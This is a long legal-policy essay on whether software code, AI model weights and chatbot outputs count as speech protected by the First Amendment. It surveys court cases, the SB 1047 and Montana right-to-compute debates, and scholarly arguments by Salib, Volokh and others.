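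Eric Corley, publisher of the hacker magazine *2600*, wrote an article about DeCSS for its website and attached the program's source code and object code. He testified that leaving them out would have been like printing a story about a picture without the picture. Eight film studios sued him under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998, which forbids distributing technology designed mainly to get around digital locks on copyrighted works. A trial judge ordered him to take the program down and to stop knowingly linking to other sites that had it.

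In *Universal City Studios, Inc. v. Corley* (2001), the Second Circuit, the appeals court for New York and two neighbouring states, agreed with Corley that code can be speech but upheld the whole order against him. The court reasoned that a novel would still be a novel if its author wrote it in ones and zeros, and that a recipe is speech even though the cook needs an oven. It held that even object code can be speech, because experienced programmers can read it.

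The judges reasoned that a recipe does nothing until someone reads it and decides to cook, whereas DeCSS could unlock a film with a mouse click, even for a user who understood none of the code. They therefore treated code as a mixture of speech and function. Because Congress had restricted DeCSS for its function, they considered the rule content-neutral and applied intermediate scrutiny. They considered preventing piracy a substantial interest and did not think the order burdened substantially more speech than necessary.

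The Second Circuit also quoted at length from the trial judge, Lewis Kaplan. He wrote that a copyright owner used to be able to trace pirated books to a printing press and shut it down, but that once somebody releases a program that defeats a security system, the only rational assumption is that people will use it. Supporters of limits on open model weights make almost the same argument. It supported the law better than it supported the order against Corley, because hundreds of other websites had begun posting DeCSS before the studios sued.

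The judges also had to explain their decision a year earlier in *Vartuli*. The defendants had sold software that told customers when to buy and sell currency futures, and had urged them to obey it with "no second-guessing". The court let regulators require the sellers to register because, although the software's instructions were in words, the sellers intended customers to follow them mechanically. The same signals might have been speech if customers had treated them as advice to consider. If judges applied this reasoning to AI, a report that a person reads could count as speech even if the same text, sent as an instruction to an automated trading system, did not.

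A law aimed at what code does can also affect people who only want to talk about it. The Congressional Research Service's *Anticircumvention under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act* mentions Edward Felten, a university professor who had defeated the protection on digital music and faced a threat of liability under the Act if he presented his findings. In *Green v. U.S. Department of Justice* (2022), government lawyers conceded that the Act did not forbid the cryptographer Matthew Green's planned book on security research, even though it would contain sample code. But the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the Act for Andrew Huang, an engineer who wanted to distribute code for bypassing the locks on digital video. Karn had met a similar distinction between a book and a working program 28 years earlier.

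### Kerr's padlock

Orin Kerr, a law professor, thought the Sixth Circuit's reasoning would make everything speech. Rozenshtein quotes his example of a person who has invented a padlock. The best way to explain how the padlock works may be to hand one over and let somebody take it apart, but that doesn't make it speech. Similarly, robbing a bank is a very effective way to teach someone how to rob one. Everything conveys information about itself, so conveying that information can't be enough to bring an activity under the First Amendment.

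Kerr's objection is convincing against the Sixth Circuit's sentence about exchanging ideas on programming. It is weaker against Fletcher's opinion, because she relied on evidence that cryptographers regularly write source code for each other to read, and researchers do not use padlocks that way. Rozenshtein takes a similar middle position. He argues that code can be speech, but that a court still has to ask whether its expressive role outweighs its functional one. In *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey* (2026), the Third Circuit ruled that the First Amendment does not cover purely functional code.

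The objection also applies to open models. A researcher may correctly say that the best way to learn how a model works is to get its weights and experiment with them. Kerr could answer that the same is true of the padlock. The researcher's point is a good reason to allow publication, but it doesn't yet show that publication is speech.

### Facts and new media

Decisions about information for human readers are more favorable to AI developers. In *Bartnicki v. Vopper* (2001), somebody had secretly recorded a phone call between two officials of a Pennsylvania teachers' union. One of them talked about blowing off school board members' front porches. Frederick Vopper, a radio host, played the tape on air, and the officials sued him under wiretapping laws that forbade anyone to disclose an illegally intercepted call.

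The Supreme Court accepted that these laws were content-neutral but ruled for Vopper, six to three, because he had taken no part in the recording and the call concerned a public issue. Justice John Paul Stevens treated disclosing information as speech rather than conduct, quoting the lower court's comment that, if disclosing and publishing information are not speech, "it is hard to imagine what does fall within that category". Two of the six justices in the majority wrote separately to stress that the ruling was narrow.

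*Sorrell v. IMS Health Inc.* (2011) concerned pharmacy records showing which drugs each doctor prescribed. Companies such as IMS Health bought the records and sold analyses to drug makers, whose salespeople used them to tailor their pitch to each doctor. Vermont barred pharmacies from selling the records for marketing, and drug makers from using them for marketing, unless the doctor consented. One appeals court, considering a similar law in New Hampshire, had called such data a commodity with no more constitutional protection than beef jerky.

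Justice Anthony Kennedy answered that "the creation and dissemination of information are speech" under the First Amendment. This sentence is attractive to AI companies because training a model arguably creates information, and publishing the model disseminates it. Taken literally, though, the sentence is so broad that it would also treat a smoke alarm's signal as speech.

Kennedy wrote that the Court could leave open whether to make an exception for this kind of data, because Vermont's law had a more basic fault. It let researchers use the records, along with groups that urged doctors to prescribe cheaper generic drugs, and barred only drug makers who wanted to use them for marketing. The Court struck down the law because it burdened particular speakers and a particular message, and Kennedy compared it to a law that stopped trade magazines from buying ink. The three dissenting justices considered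 it an ordinary regulation of commerce.

*Sorrell* would therefore be a good precedent against a state that barred AI companies from analysing public court records while letting banks and universities analyse them. It would help a developer much less against a computing cap that applied regardless of the information processed, unless the developer could show that the cap was really aimed at makers of language models.

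Four days after *Sorrell*, the Supreme Court struck down California's ban on selling violent video games to minors in *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association*. California had argued that the ban was justified partly because players take part in the violence. Justice Antonin Scalia replied that readers had been choosing how adventure stories end since at least 1969. He wrote that games communicate ideas through characters, dialogue and plot, as books do, and also through the player's interaction with the game. He repeated *Burstyn*'s principle that the basic rules of free speech do not change when a new medium appears. Justice Samuel Alito agreed that the law was invalid, but he warned against assuming that a new technology is just like an older one.

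California also lost because it could not show that violent games harmed minors. Its studies found only a correlation between the games and aggression, and under strict scrutiny the Court would not accept a prediction of harm in place of proof.

The decision also suggests a way for developers to avoid Kerr's objection. Rozenshtein points out that the government could not ban the sale of a video game, even though he thinks its object code is not protected in itself, because the ban would violate the rights of people who want to play. In the same way, a rule on model weights might violate users' rights even if the weights express nothing. He adds that most users reach models through a company's servers and so do not need the weights. That reply does not cover a user who can only get the model she wants by running it herself.

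### A mushroom book and a flight chart

Courts have also had to distinguish information from tools in injury cases. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people consulted *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms*, then picked and ate wild mushrooms that made them so ill they needed liver transplants. They sued the book's American publisher, partly under product liability law, which can make a seller pay for a defective product without proof of carelessness.

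The Ninth Circuit ruled for the publisher. It held that this kind of liability covers physical things and not the ideas in a book, and that the publisher had no duty to check the author's facts. The judges worried that the threat of lawsuits would make authors and publishers afraid to share ideas.

The mushroom hunters compared the encyclopedia to aeronautical charts, which are also information printed on paper and whose makers courts had already held liable for defects. The judges answered that a chart is a highly technical tool, like a compass, whereas the encyclopedia was like a book on how to use a compass. They added that software that failed to do what its designers intended might also count as a product.

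*Winter* is a ruling on liability, not on how far government may restrict publication, although the judges plainly had free speech in mind. The ruling is hard to reconcile with a literal reading of Kennedy's sentence in *Sorrell*. A chart consists of facts that a pilot reads, yet the judges classed it with compasses because of how pilots use it. A chatbot that answers a question about mushrooms resembles the encyclopedia. If an airline let the same model plot its planes' approach to a runway, it would be using the model as a chart.

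### Search results

Search engines raised this problem on a much larger scale, because software chooses and orders the results and nobody at the company reads most of them. A company called Search King sued Google for lowering its ranking score, and in 2003 a federal judge in Oklahoma dismissed the suit. She reasoned that the score was Google's opinion of a website's importance, that nobody could prove this opinion false, and that the First Amendment protected it.

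Law professor Eugene Volokh and lawyer Donald Falk developed this view in a 2012 paper that Google commissioned. They compared a search engine to a newspaper editor or guidebook author, who also selects other people's material and decides what goes first. Software sorts the results, but engineers wrote it to reflect their judgment about what users will find helpful. Volokh and Falk concluded that the government may not dictate the results, even in the name of fairness.

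A federal judge in New York, Jesse Furman, relied on their paper in *Zhang v. Baidu.com Inc.* (2014). Eight New York residents who wrote and made videos in support of democracy in China sued Baidu, a Chinese search engine, for $16 million under civil rights laws, alleging that it left their work out of its US search results. Furman dismissed the case, holding that Baidu was exercising editorial judgment about political ideas and that the First Amendment protected its choice to disfavor democracy just as it protected the plaintiffs' right to promote it. Users who disliked the results could easily switch to another search engine. Furman thought there was a strong argument for protecting nearly all search results, but he did not need to decide that question.

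The plaintiffs believed that Baidu was censoring them on behalf of the Chinese government. The First Amendment still protected Baidu, because the American government would have been interfering with speech if a court had awarded damages. A developer that trained its chatbot to avoid criticising a foreign government could raise the same defence.

Tim Wu, a law professor at Columbia, disagreed with Volokh and Falk. In a 2013 article, *Machine Speech*, he argued that courts usually deny First Amendment protection to things that carry or handle information mainly to perform a task. A telephone company, for example, has no free speech right in the calls it connects. Wu considered newspapers, blogs and video games protected because their makers offer them to the public to read, watch or play. He considered search engines mostly unprotected because people use them to find what others have written.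 He worried that companies would otherwise use the First Amendment to escape ordinary laws on competition and privacy.

His worry about competition law is somewhat overstated. The Supreme Court has applied antitrust law to newspapers since the 1940s, even though they are clearly speakers. Usefulness is also a poor test by itself, because it would exclude guidebooks and dictionaries, which people buy to get things done. But Volokh and Falk's test covers too much. Engineers make judgments when they write almost any program that sorts things, including one that ranks loan applicants by risk, and few people would consider a refused loan to be speech.

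Wu's distinction fits *Zhang* badly. The plaintiffs alleged that Baidu had deliberately suppressed a political viewpoint, which would make it more like a partisan newspaper than a telephone company. His argument is much stronger when someone searches for a pharmacy's closing time.

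## The case that AI is an information tool, and the first proposals to license it, 2023 to 2025

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. On May 16, 2023, its chief executive, Sam Altman, proposed to a Senate subcommittee a new agency that would license AI work above a certain level of capability and could take licences away. Later that month Microsoft proposed licences for the most capable models and for the data centres they run in. In September, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley published a plan for an independent body to license developers of models as sophisticated as GPT-4. Congress enacted none of these proposals. By May 2025 Altman had changed his mind, and he told senators that making companies get approval before a release would be disastrous.

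These proposals treated AI as a dangerous product, much as older laws treat drugs and aircraft. Opponents replied that people mainly use AI to find information and write, and the information-tool argument took its present form in those replies.

### The 2023 executive order

President Joe Biden's executive order of October 30, 2023 used the Defense Production Act, a law from the Korean War, to make companies report any plan to train a model with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. It did not require them to get a licence. They had to tell the government how they protected the training run, who held the weights and how the model performed in safety tests. A chip that performs a quadrillion operations a second, about the speed of the best ones in 2023, would take more than 3,000 years to reach that threshold, and ten thousand of them would take about four months. For models trained mainly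 on biological sequences such as DNA, the threshold was a thousand times lower. Owners of computing clusters capable of 10²⁰ operations a second had to report them too.

Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, whose venture capital firm invests in AI startups, attacked the order on a podcast in July 2024 while explaining why they were endorsing Donald Trump. Andreessen said officials were setting up "an OPEC of AI", a cartel of the biggest companies (Fortune, 2024). That overstates what the reporting rule did, since a company could train any model as long as it told the government. A better complaint is that the rule would help create a register of large training runs, which the government would need before it could license them.

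Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office. But by May 2026 his administration was reviving government review of powerful models before release, according to Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*. In August, officials told a few companies that the administration would not publish the framework for these voluntary reviews. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told Semafor that the framework was a "de facto licensing regime" and would probably be more arbitrary than anything Biden had done.

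### California's Senate Bill 1047

State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. It went further than the executive order because it could keep a model off the market. The version that the legislature passed in August covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and more than $100 million to train. It also covered modified versions of those models if the modification took at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations and cost more than $10 million. A startup adapting one of Meta's models for legal research would have spent far less than $10 million.

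Before training, a developer had to protect the model against theft, make sure it could shut down every copy it controlled, and write a safety protocol. Before release, it had to test whether the model could cause or materially enable a "critical harm", keep records of the tests, and take reasonable care to install safeguards. It could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm. Critical harms included mass casualties from biological or nuclear weapons, and at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure.

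The bill excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably get elsewhere, so a model could repeat what was in a chemistry textbook. This exception answers much of the objection that California was suppressing knowledge. It would still have left room for the dispute the government had with *The Progressive* about whether public facts become dangerous when somebody combines them, and a good model is very useful for combining facts.

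SB 1047 also would not have required a licence, although opponents often discussed it as if it would. Developers would have decided for themselves whether to release a model, without an official's approval, and the state attorney general could have sued if they judged badly. A cautious company might still have held a model back because it couldn't predict what a court would call reasonable.

Salib, Bloomfield and Rozenshtein (2024), in *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem*, defended the bill against the charge of censorship, though they disagreed about whether it was good policy. When they wrote in June, the bill still asked developers either to certify that they had reasonably excluded hazardous capabilities or to take precautions. They regarded general models as tools that people can use to write an essay or design a protein, and argued that tools for expression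 get some constitutional protection, but less than expression itself. They conceded that California could violate the First Amendment by rejecting certifications without reading them or by deliberately setting impossible standards. But they thought the state could lawfully impose a sincere safety test even if no developer yet knew how to pass it.

This last distinction would be hard to apply. A developer facing an impossible test can't easily tell whether the regulator is sincere, and a judge would have to infer it from the regulator's statements and conduct, as with Huey Long's newspaper tax. The distinction is still reasonable, because a regulator who refuses to approve a reactor design that nobody can make safe is doing the job properly.

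Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024. He objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller specialised ones might be just as dangerous, and that it applied whether or not a model was used in a risky setting. His veto message did not mention free speech. A year later he signed a milder law that requires large developers to publish their safety plans.

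Many opponents of licensing shared Newsom's preference for regulating uses instead of models. This is often sensible policy, but it can make the constitutional problem worse, because a rule on how chatbots discuss elections is content-based, while a threshold for model size probably isn't.

### Howard's case for open models

Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of fast.ai, which teaches people to build AI systems, published the fullest early argument against licensing, *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*, in July 2023. He argues that nobody can guarantee that a general-purpose tool, whether a computer or a pen and paper, will never do harm. A regulator who insists on harmless models will therefore have to stop the public from having the models themselves and allow only a filtered service such as ChatGPT. Employees of the AI companies will keep full access, as will anyone able to steal the weights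 or rich enough to train a model. Howard argues that if AI becomes as powerful as the advocates of licensing fear, those few groups will have enormous power over everybody else.

He compared this with the centuries before the Enlightenment, when a small class controlled learning, and warned that licensing could undo what society had gained since. Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) had made a similar point that May in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, arguing from the history of technology that the greatest risks come from the people who control it.

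Howard's argument depends on whether wide access helps defenders more than attackers. It may do so in software, because a company can use the same model as an attacker to find and fix its own weak points. Defenders would probably not have the advantage against a new pathogen, since one person could release it in an afternoon and a vaccine takes months to make and distribute. Howard acknowledges that the balance between defending society and letting it defend itself is delicate.

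The Abundance Institute, a pro-technology non-profit, gave a more practical account of what open models are good for. Biden's order had asked the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, part of the Commerce Department, to report on these models. In the institute's comment to the agency, Chilson and Whitehair (2024) explained that they were building tools on Mixtral, an open model from the French company Mistral. Mixtral was cheap enough that they could run far more experiments per donated dollar, and using it meant they did not depend on a company whose political positions they might want to oppose.

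Chilson and Whitehair preferred penalties for concrete harm after it happens, whatever kind of model the culprit used. They compared weights to the paper roll in a player piano, which a federal judge had described in 1996 as protected even though it directs the instrument and not a musician. But punched cards can also direct a loom, and few people would call a rule about looms censorship, so the comparison doesn't settle whether weights are protected. Their stronger argument was that websites that host models and people who write with them have speech interests too, as well as those who publish weights. In July 2024 the agency recommended that the government keep monitoring open models but not restrict them for now.

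### The meeting about mathematics

The most widely repeated story in this debate comes from a White House meeting in May 2024. Andreessen said that he and Horowitz had warned officials that regulating AI as a technology could mean banning kinds of mathematics. By his account, the officials replied that the government had made whole areas of physics secret in the nuclear era and could do the same to "any area of math that we think is leading in a bad direction". He said he was quoting them verbatim, and that he couldn't tolerate the possibility of linear algebra becoming a state secret.

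Horowitz repeated the story in milder words in The Innermost Loop's *A Conversation with Ben Horowitz* (2026). He remembered telling one official that restricting models amounted to outlawing mathematics, and the official answering, "Yes, we can do that", with nuclear physics as the precedent. His account supports Andreessen's on what was discussed, but Horowitz is Andreessen's business partner, and in his version an official says only that the government has the power to restrict models, whereas in Andreessen's, officials say how they will use it.

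Andreessen also told the podcaster Joe Rogan that officials at the same meeting had advised him not to fund AI startups, because the government would allow only two or three companies and would control them, according to Washington Examiner's *Why this tech billionaire left a White House meeting last spring*. The published denials concern this second claim. Former Biden officials disputed it in The Atlantic's *The Venture-Capital Populist* (2026), saying that, if anything, those present had predicted that such an expensive technology would end up with a few large companies. Altman, whose company would have gained from the supposed plan, also said he didn't think the claim was true, in Fox Business' *ChatGPT CEO talks Elon Musk feud, criticizes Biden admin AI regulation*. He said he had been in meetings with the administration and other companies and never heard anything like it.

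The administration's public record doesn't fit a plan of that kind either. Ezra Klein, interviewing Biden's AI adviser Ben Buchanan for the *New York Times* in *The Government Knows AGI Is Coming* (2025), summed up its approach as voluntary except for the sharing of safety data. But none of these people addressed the remark about mathematics. An official very likely did mention nuclear secrecy, but there is little evidence that anyone was preparing to apply it to AI.

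Classifying AI research would also have been difficult. The presidential order on classification lets officials classify only information that the government owns, produces or controls, and it exempts basic research with no clear connection to national security. The Atomic Energy Act reaches private work, but only on nuclear subjects. Congress would almost certainly have to pass a new law before the government could make a professor's theorem about neural networks secret. Physics also remained a public field during the Cold War. The United States kept weapon designs secret, but it released a great deal of reactor research in 1955, and physicists kept publishing about the nucleus throughout the period.

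Andreessen is right that AI is mathematics, but this proves less than he wants. A bank's fraud filter and a missile's guidance system are mathematics too. If Congress capped the size of training runs, students could still learn linear algebra and researchers could still publish any theorem. His objection is much stronger against classifying research, because the government would then be forbidding people to communicate an idea. Mark and Scher seriously considered this kind of restriction in 2025.

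### Speaking, learning and thinking

The Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE), a civil liberties group that began by defending speech on university campuses, makes the argument in more familiar legal terms. Its *Another year, another session of AI overregulation* (2026) describes AI as "a tool people use to communicate ideas, access information, and generate knowledge". That phrase combines three claims, each of which helps in a different kind of case.

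The claim about communicating ideas concerns people who use AI to speak. A woman who uses a chatbot to draft a letter to her senator is speaking, and a law that took the chatbot away would make that harder. Scientific American's *Does the First Amendment Confer a ‘Right to Compute’?* (2023) gives the example of Refik Anadol, whose AI-generated *Unsupervised* filled a 24-foot wall at the Museum of Modern Art in New York. It also discusses a hypothetical government limit on the size of models. Supporters would say that the limit applies to computation and doesn't target any particular idea, so any effect on artists is incidental. Opponents would answer that generative AI mostly produces writing and pictures, so the effect on expression is central.

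Supporters of a frontier cap have the stronger argument here. Anadol made *Unsupervised* with a model far smaller than any the cap would restrict, and the letter writer could also manage with a smaller model. The opponents' case would be stronger if someone could show that some kind of expression is possible only with the largest models.

People who use AI to get information are acting as listeners, and their free speech interest is strongest against rules that govern the answers they get. FIRE objects to state bills that would make users prove their age or identity before talking to a chatbot, because users would lose the ability to read anonymously. It also objects to bills that forbid developers to train chatbots to give "emotional support", because the legislature would be regulating the tone of a conversation. Someone asking a chatbot about their depression would notice such a rule at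 once, but might never learn of a cap on computing power.

Andreessen also worries about access to information, but he mostly blames companies. According to UnHerd, he has called AI a "censorship machine", citing the Google chatbot that drew a black George Washington. He was a small early investor in The Free Press, and in its interview *Marc Andreessen on AI, Tech, Censorship, and Dining with Trump*, he called AI censorship a million times more dangerous than censorship on social media. The First Amendment does not stop Google from deciding what its chatbot produces. If Andreessen is right about the danger, it is a reason to keep many competing models available, as Howard wants, but a poor reason to let officials correct the answers.

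The claim that AI is an aid to thought is the hardest to fit into existing law. Suppose an engineer works through a design at home with a model on her own computer and shows the results to nobody. She has no audience, and it isn't obvious that anyone is speaking to her. Her best precedent is probably *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969), in which the Supreme Court held that Georgia could not punish a man for having obscene films in his home, because government has no business controlling what people think in private. But in *United States v. 12 200-Ft. Reels of Film* (1973), the Court let the government seize obscene films that a traveller was importing for his own use. By analogy, the engineer might have a right to run a model she already has but no right to obtain one.

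### Software that acts

All three claims describe a person who reads what a model produces and then decides what to do. That description is increasingly incomplete. Horowitz himself predicts that AI will be "a full-out economic actor", and his firm has funded a bank for AI systems because they can't open ordinary accounts. An agent that moves money between accounts may not give anyone any information. Scientific American similarly argues that a programmer may express something by writing a driverless car's software, but the car doesn't express anything by running it to get through traffic.

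Advocates can reply that the same model both answers questions and takes actions, so a government that withholds it for fear of its actions also takes away its answers. This is a good argument against a training cap or a ban on releasing weights, but not against a rule on the action itself. If a state required people to register before using an agent to trade shares, anyone could still ask the model to explain a balance sheet without registering.

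### Licensed tools

FIRE compares AI with the printing press and the camera, and argues that existing law covers most misuse. On this view, fraud is illegal whatever tool is used, so the state should punish the fraudster rather than restrict the tool. This approach works well for fraud, because a court can order repayment, but less well for the mass-casualty attacks that SB 1047 addressed, because the attacker may be dead and no one could afford to compensate the victims.

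The law also regulates some instruments of expression. A television crew that films a fire from a helicopter needs a licensed pilot. Radio stations need a federal licence to broadcast, and in *National Broadcasting Co. v. United States* (1943) the Supreme Court held that refusing a licence on public-interest grounds does not abridge free speech.

But these licences exist for reasons unrelated to ideas. Pilots need them because helicopters can crash, and broadcasters need them because two stations on the same frequency interfere with each other. In *Reno v. ACLU* (1997), the Supreme Court declined to treat the internet like broadcasting, partly because the internet had no comparable shortage of space. AI models don't interfere with each other either, so a licence for AI would have to be justified by danger, as a pilot's is. The comparison with pilots is weak if officials mainly fear what people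 will learn from a model.

### Montana's right to compute

Advocates who doubted that courts would accept their reading of the First Amendment could ask legislatures to put the right they claimed into law. Montana's legislature passed such a bill, and Governor Greg Gianforte signed it on April 16, 2025, according to Montana Free Press' *2025 Capitol Tracker* (2025). The James Madison Institute's *Safeguarding Computational Liberty in America*, which argues for such laws, calls Montana the first jurisdiction in the world to enact one.

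Under the Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025), government restrictions on people's ability to own or use "computational resources" for lawful purposes must be "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to fulfill a compelling government interest". This test is close to strict scrutiny, and a court could apply it without first deciding whether a restriction was content-based. A county that limited how many processors a resident could run at home might have to meet a test that courts normally apply to censorship.

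The Act defines computational resources extremely broadly, to include any tool, digital or analogue, that helps with storing or processing information. But the operative sentence adds that the restriction is one "which infringes on citizens' fundamental rights to property and free expression". If those words merely describe every limit on computing, the Act is very strong. If they are a condition, a challenger must first prove that a limit infringes one of those rights, which reopens the argument about whether computing is expression. The legislature's finding that any restriction must pass the test favours the first, broader reading.

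The Act also lists four interests that count as compelling:

1. Making operators of AI-controlled critical infrastructure, such as a power plant, adopt a risk policy.
2. Dealing with conduct that deceives or defrauds the public.
3. Protecting people, especially minors, from those who knowingly distribute harmful deepfakes.
4. Preventing nuisances from data centres.

The list is open-ended, so a court could add the prevention of a biological attack. An earlier draft of the bill accepted only interests in public health or safety. Legislators dropped that limit, so the final Act gives officials a wider choice of reasons, but they must still show that a restriction is necessary.

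The Act also binds only state and local government. It disclaims any effect on federal law, which a state could not override anyway, so Biden's reporting rule would have applied in Montana as it did elsewhere. A later Montana legislature could amend the Act or pass a computing cap despite it, because an ordinary statute can't bind future legislatures. According to the Act's findings, the right already exists within the state constitution's guarantees of property and expression, but Montana's courts have final authority on that question.

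In 2025, New Hampshire legislators proposed a constitutional amendment to protect the right to compute, which would last longer than a statute. The American Legislative Exchange Council, which drafts bills for conservative state legislators, has adopted a model right-to-compute act for states to copy.

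## Whether what a model says is protected speech, 2023 to 2026

Montana's Act doesn't bind Congress, so anyone challenging a federal limit on AI will have to rely on the First Amendment. Since 2023 law professors have argued mostly about whether the amendment protects a model's output. The question affects building chatbots as well as using them, because a rule on which models a company may release will usually depend on the models' output in tests.

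*AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech* (Salib, 2024) explains why a law requiring AI models to be safe looks content-based. Nobody writes a model's weights by hand, and nobody can read them well enough to tell whether the model is safe, so a legislature can't just require safe weights. It has to let the company train the model, see how the model answers dangerous questions, and forbid the release if the answers are bad enough. Whether the company may release the model therefore depends on the content of those answers.

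If output is protected speech, the rule would face strict scrutiny or the test from *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969). Under *Brandenburg*, government may punish a call to crime only if the speaker intends to cause imminent lawless action and is likely to succeed. Salib, a law professor in Houston and one of the three lawyers who defended California's SB 1047, thinks good safety laws would struggle under either standard. Developers don't intend their models to cause harm, and models are tested before release, long before any attack is imminent.

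He accepts that a ban limited to recipes for the nerve agent VX might survive strict scrutiny. But users often get around a model's refusals, so he wants regulators to have a margin of safety. They might hold back a model that explains how to make tear gas or rat poison, because a determined user could probably get it to explain VX as well. A judge applying strict scrutiny could object that the government was forbidding far more than it needed to.

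Suppose one user asks a chatbot why American customs officers used to seize copies of James Joyce's *Ulysses*, and another asks how to make a nerve agent at home. Almost everyone would like a government to be able to prevent the second answer but not the first, but it is hard to find somebody whose rights lead to that result. Aswad (2026), in *A New Frontier for an International Right with No Frontiers*, describes scholars as divided between those who base protection for what a model says at least on users' rights to receive information and to create their own speech, and those who would not recognise this protection at all.

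### The developer

Eugene Volokh, who had defended the rights of search engines in 2012, wrote *Freedom of Speech and AI Output* (2023) with Mark Lemley, a law professor at Stanford, and Peter Henderson, a computer scientist. They compare an AI company to a newspaper publisher. The company chooses training data and rewards some answers over others to produce reliable answers, just as the publisher hires reporters and sets their working rules to produce reliable news.

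They give this comparison little weight. A company's hiring decisions also affect what it publishes, and they doubt that the First Amendment protects all of those decisions. Nobody at an AI company writes or ever sees most of its model's answers. They mention a colleague's comparison of AI output to patterns in clouds, in which people can find meaning that nobody put there. They think this goes too far the other way, since developers design models to produce text that people will understand. They leave the question open because they think users' rights may make it unnecessary to answer.

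Salib argues firmly that what a general model says is not protected speech. He contrasts such a model with *Papers, Please*, a video game in which the player checks passports for a totalitarian state. The game's creator wanted to say something about tyranny and made every part of the game fit that message. A developer of a general model, by contrast, wants it to be able to say almost anything. GPT-4 can describe the mating behaviour of the western corn rootworm, about which OpenAI's engineers probably knew nothing and certainly had no message to convey.

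Further training can give a model good manners or even Buddhist values, but Salib compares this to raising a child. A girl whose mother has taught her to be kind may say she loves Aunt Jennifer. Nobody takes this as a statement by the mother, who may not like Jennifer.

This argument is persuasive about rootworms, but less so when a company has decided how its chatbot should handle a particular subject, such as abortion or a disputed election, and has trained it accordingly. A law requiring the chatbot to handle that subject differently would directly overrule the company's decision. Salib partly allows for this objection. He accepts that training a model might be expressive in itself, although he doubts that rating its answers usually is, and he agrees that a company may be speaking when it chooses to post an answer on its website.

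Developers now rely mainly on *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024). The decision concerned 2021 laws in Florida and Texas that restricted the power of large social media platforms to remove or demote posts. The Supreme Court sent both cases back without deciding whether the laws were valid, because the appeals courts had not considered everything the laws covered. But the majority treated a platform's choice of posts as expressive and said that a state may not interfere with that choice to impose its own idea of ideological balance.

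Justice Amy Coney Barrett joined that opinion and wrote a concurrence. She imagined employees who decide to remove posts supporting a certain candidate and write an algorithm to find them. The First Amendment protects that decision, she wrote, even if software does most of the deleting. She then imagined owners who "hand the reins to an AI tool" and ask it to remove hateful posts, leaving a language model to judge what is hateful. She asked, without answering, whether any human being had made an expressive choice in that case.

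Her opinion doesn't bind other judges, and a critic at The Volokh Conspiracy, a law professors' blog, complained that she was discussing questions the case didn't raise. But EPIC's *In NetChoice Cases, Supreme Court Labels a Surprisingly Narrow Class* points out that three more of the nine justices, Alito, Thomas and Gorsuch, also suggested that decisions by black-box algorithms might get less protection because they are further removed from human judgment. The four justices' doubts apply even more strongly to a chatbot, which composes the text as well as sorting it.

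Corbin Barthold, then at the think tank TechFreedom, rejects Barrett's suggestion in *AI + 1A* (2026). He argues that a company makes its editorial choices when it selects data, sets training aims and designs safeguards, and that courts can't sensibly demand another human choice behind each output. He is right that such a demand would be hard to apply. A newspaper's editor doesn't choose every sentence either, but a reporter or somebody else at the paper does, and that person has her own First Amendment rights.

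For the same reason, Salib doesn't think it helps that most developers are corporations. In *Citizens United v. FEC* (2010), the Supreme Court protected corporate speech because a corporation is an association of citizens. On his reading, a company can raise only the claims that a human behind it could raise.

If a company has trained its chatbot to discuss banned books frankly, the answer about *Ulysses* carries out a human decision, and *Moody* should support the company's claim that the answer is its protected speech. The claim is much weaker if nobody at the company ever thought about banned books. Developers hardly ever want to give the answer about nerve agents. They train their models to refuse such requests, so a ban on it would only enforce the company's own policy. The developer's claim is therefore weakest for the most dangerous answers, but it would protect the answer about *Ulysses*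 only if the company happened to have a policy on banned books.

### The user

People also use chatbots to prepare their own speech, which Volokh and colleagues compare to filming the police. Several appeals courts have held that the First Amendment protects people who record officers in public, although they aren't yet saying anything, because they can show the recording later. On this view, using a chatbot to prepare speech deserves as much protection as recording does.

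Salib replies that a model's answer is not the speech of the person who asked for it. He asked GPT-4 for a haiku about fettuccine alfredo, and the poem mentioned cream, which the traditional recipe doesn't contain. If he had asked a friend for the poem, the mistake would have been the friend's, not his. He agrees that a user who reads a poem or slogan and then posts it has adopted it as her own speech. A safety rule would leave her free to do that, because it limits only what the model may produce.

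*The Disintegration of Free Speech* (2026) objects more broadly that denying protection to AI-generated content removes human agency from a new way of communicating. This objection applies better to people who revise a prompt thirty times to get the picture they have in mind than to people who ask one question and read the answer.

Salib concedes that even if outputs are nobody's protected speech, people use them as tools for speaking, as they use loudspeakers and paper. He therefore accepts that courts should apply intermediate scrutiny to rules on outputs, whereas Volokh and colleagues want full protection. Under intermediate scrutiny, the government would need a reason unrelated to suppressing ideas and would have to leave people other ways to express themselves.

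This test gives sensible results for both requests. A student could use the answer about *Ulysses* in an essay on censorship, and it is hard to think of a reason to withhold it other than dislike of the book or its history. A ban on nerve agent recipes has an obvious reason, and hardly anyone needs such a recipe to say something.

However, Salib's argument for intermediate scrutiny has a gap, because a ban on recipes still singles out certain content. He relies on *City of Renton v. Playtime Theatres* (1986), in which the Supreme Court let a city restrict where adult cinemas could open. The Court treated the zoning rule as content-neutral because the city was concerned about crime near the cinemas rather than the films themselves. Salib argues that a safety law likewise aims to prevent deaths rather than suppress ideas.

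But a neighbourhood can decline without a film's audience learning anything from it, whereas a recipe for a nerve agent does harm only when somebody reads and follows it. In *Boos v. Barry* (1988), the lead opinion refused to count listeners' reactions among the side effects that had justified the rule in *Renton*. The Court also applied a demanding test in *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project*, where the government feared what terrorist groups would do with lessons in international law. Salib's argument works better for a model that carries out a cyberattack itself, since nobody has to read the code before it causes damage.

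### The model

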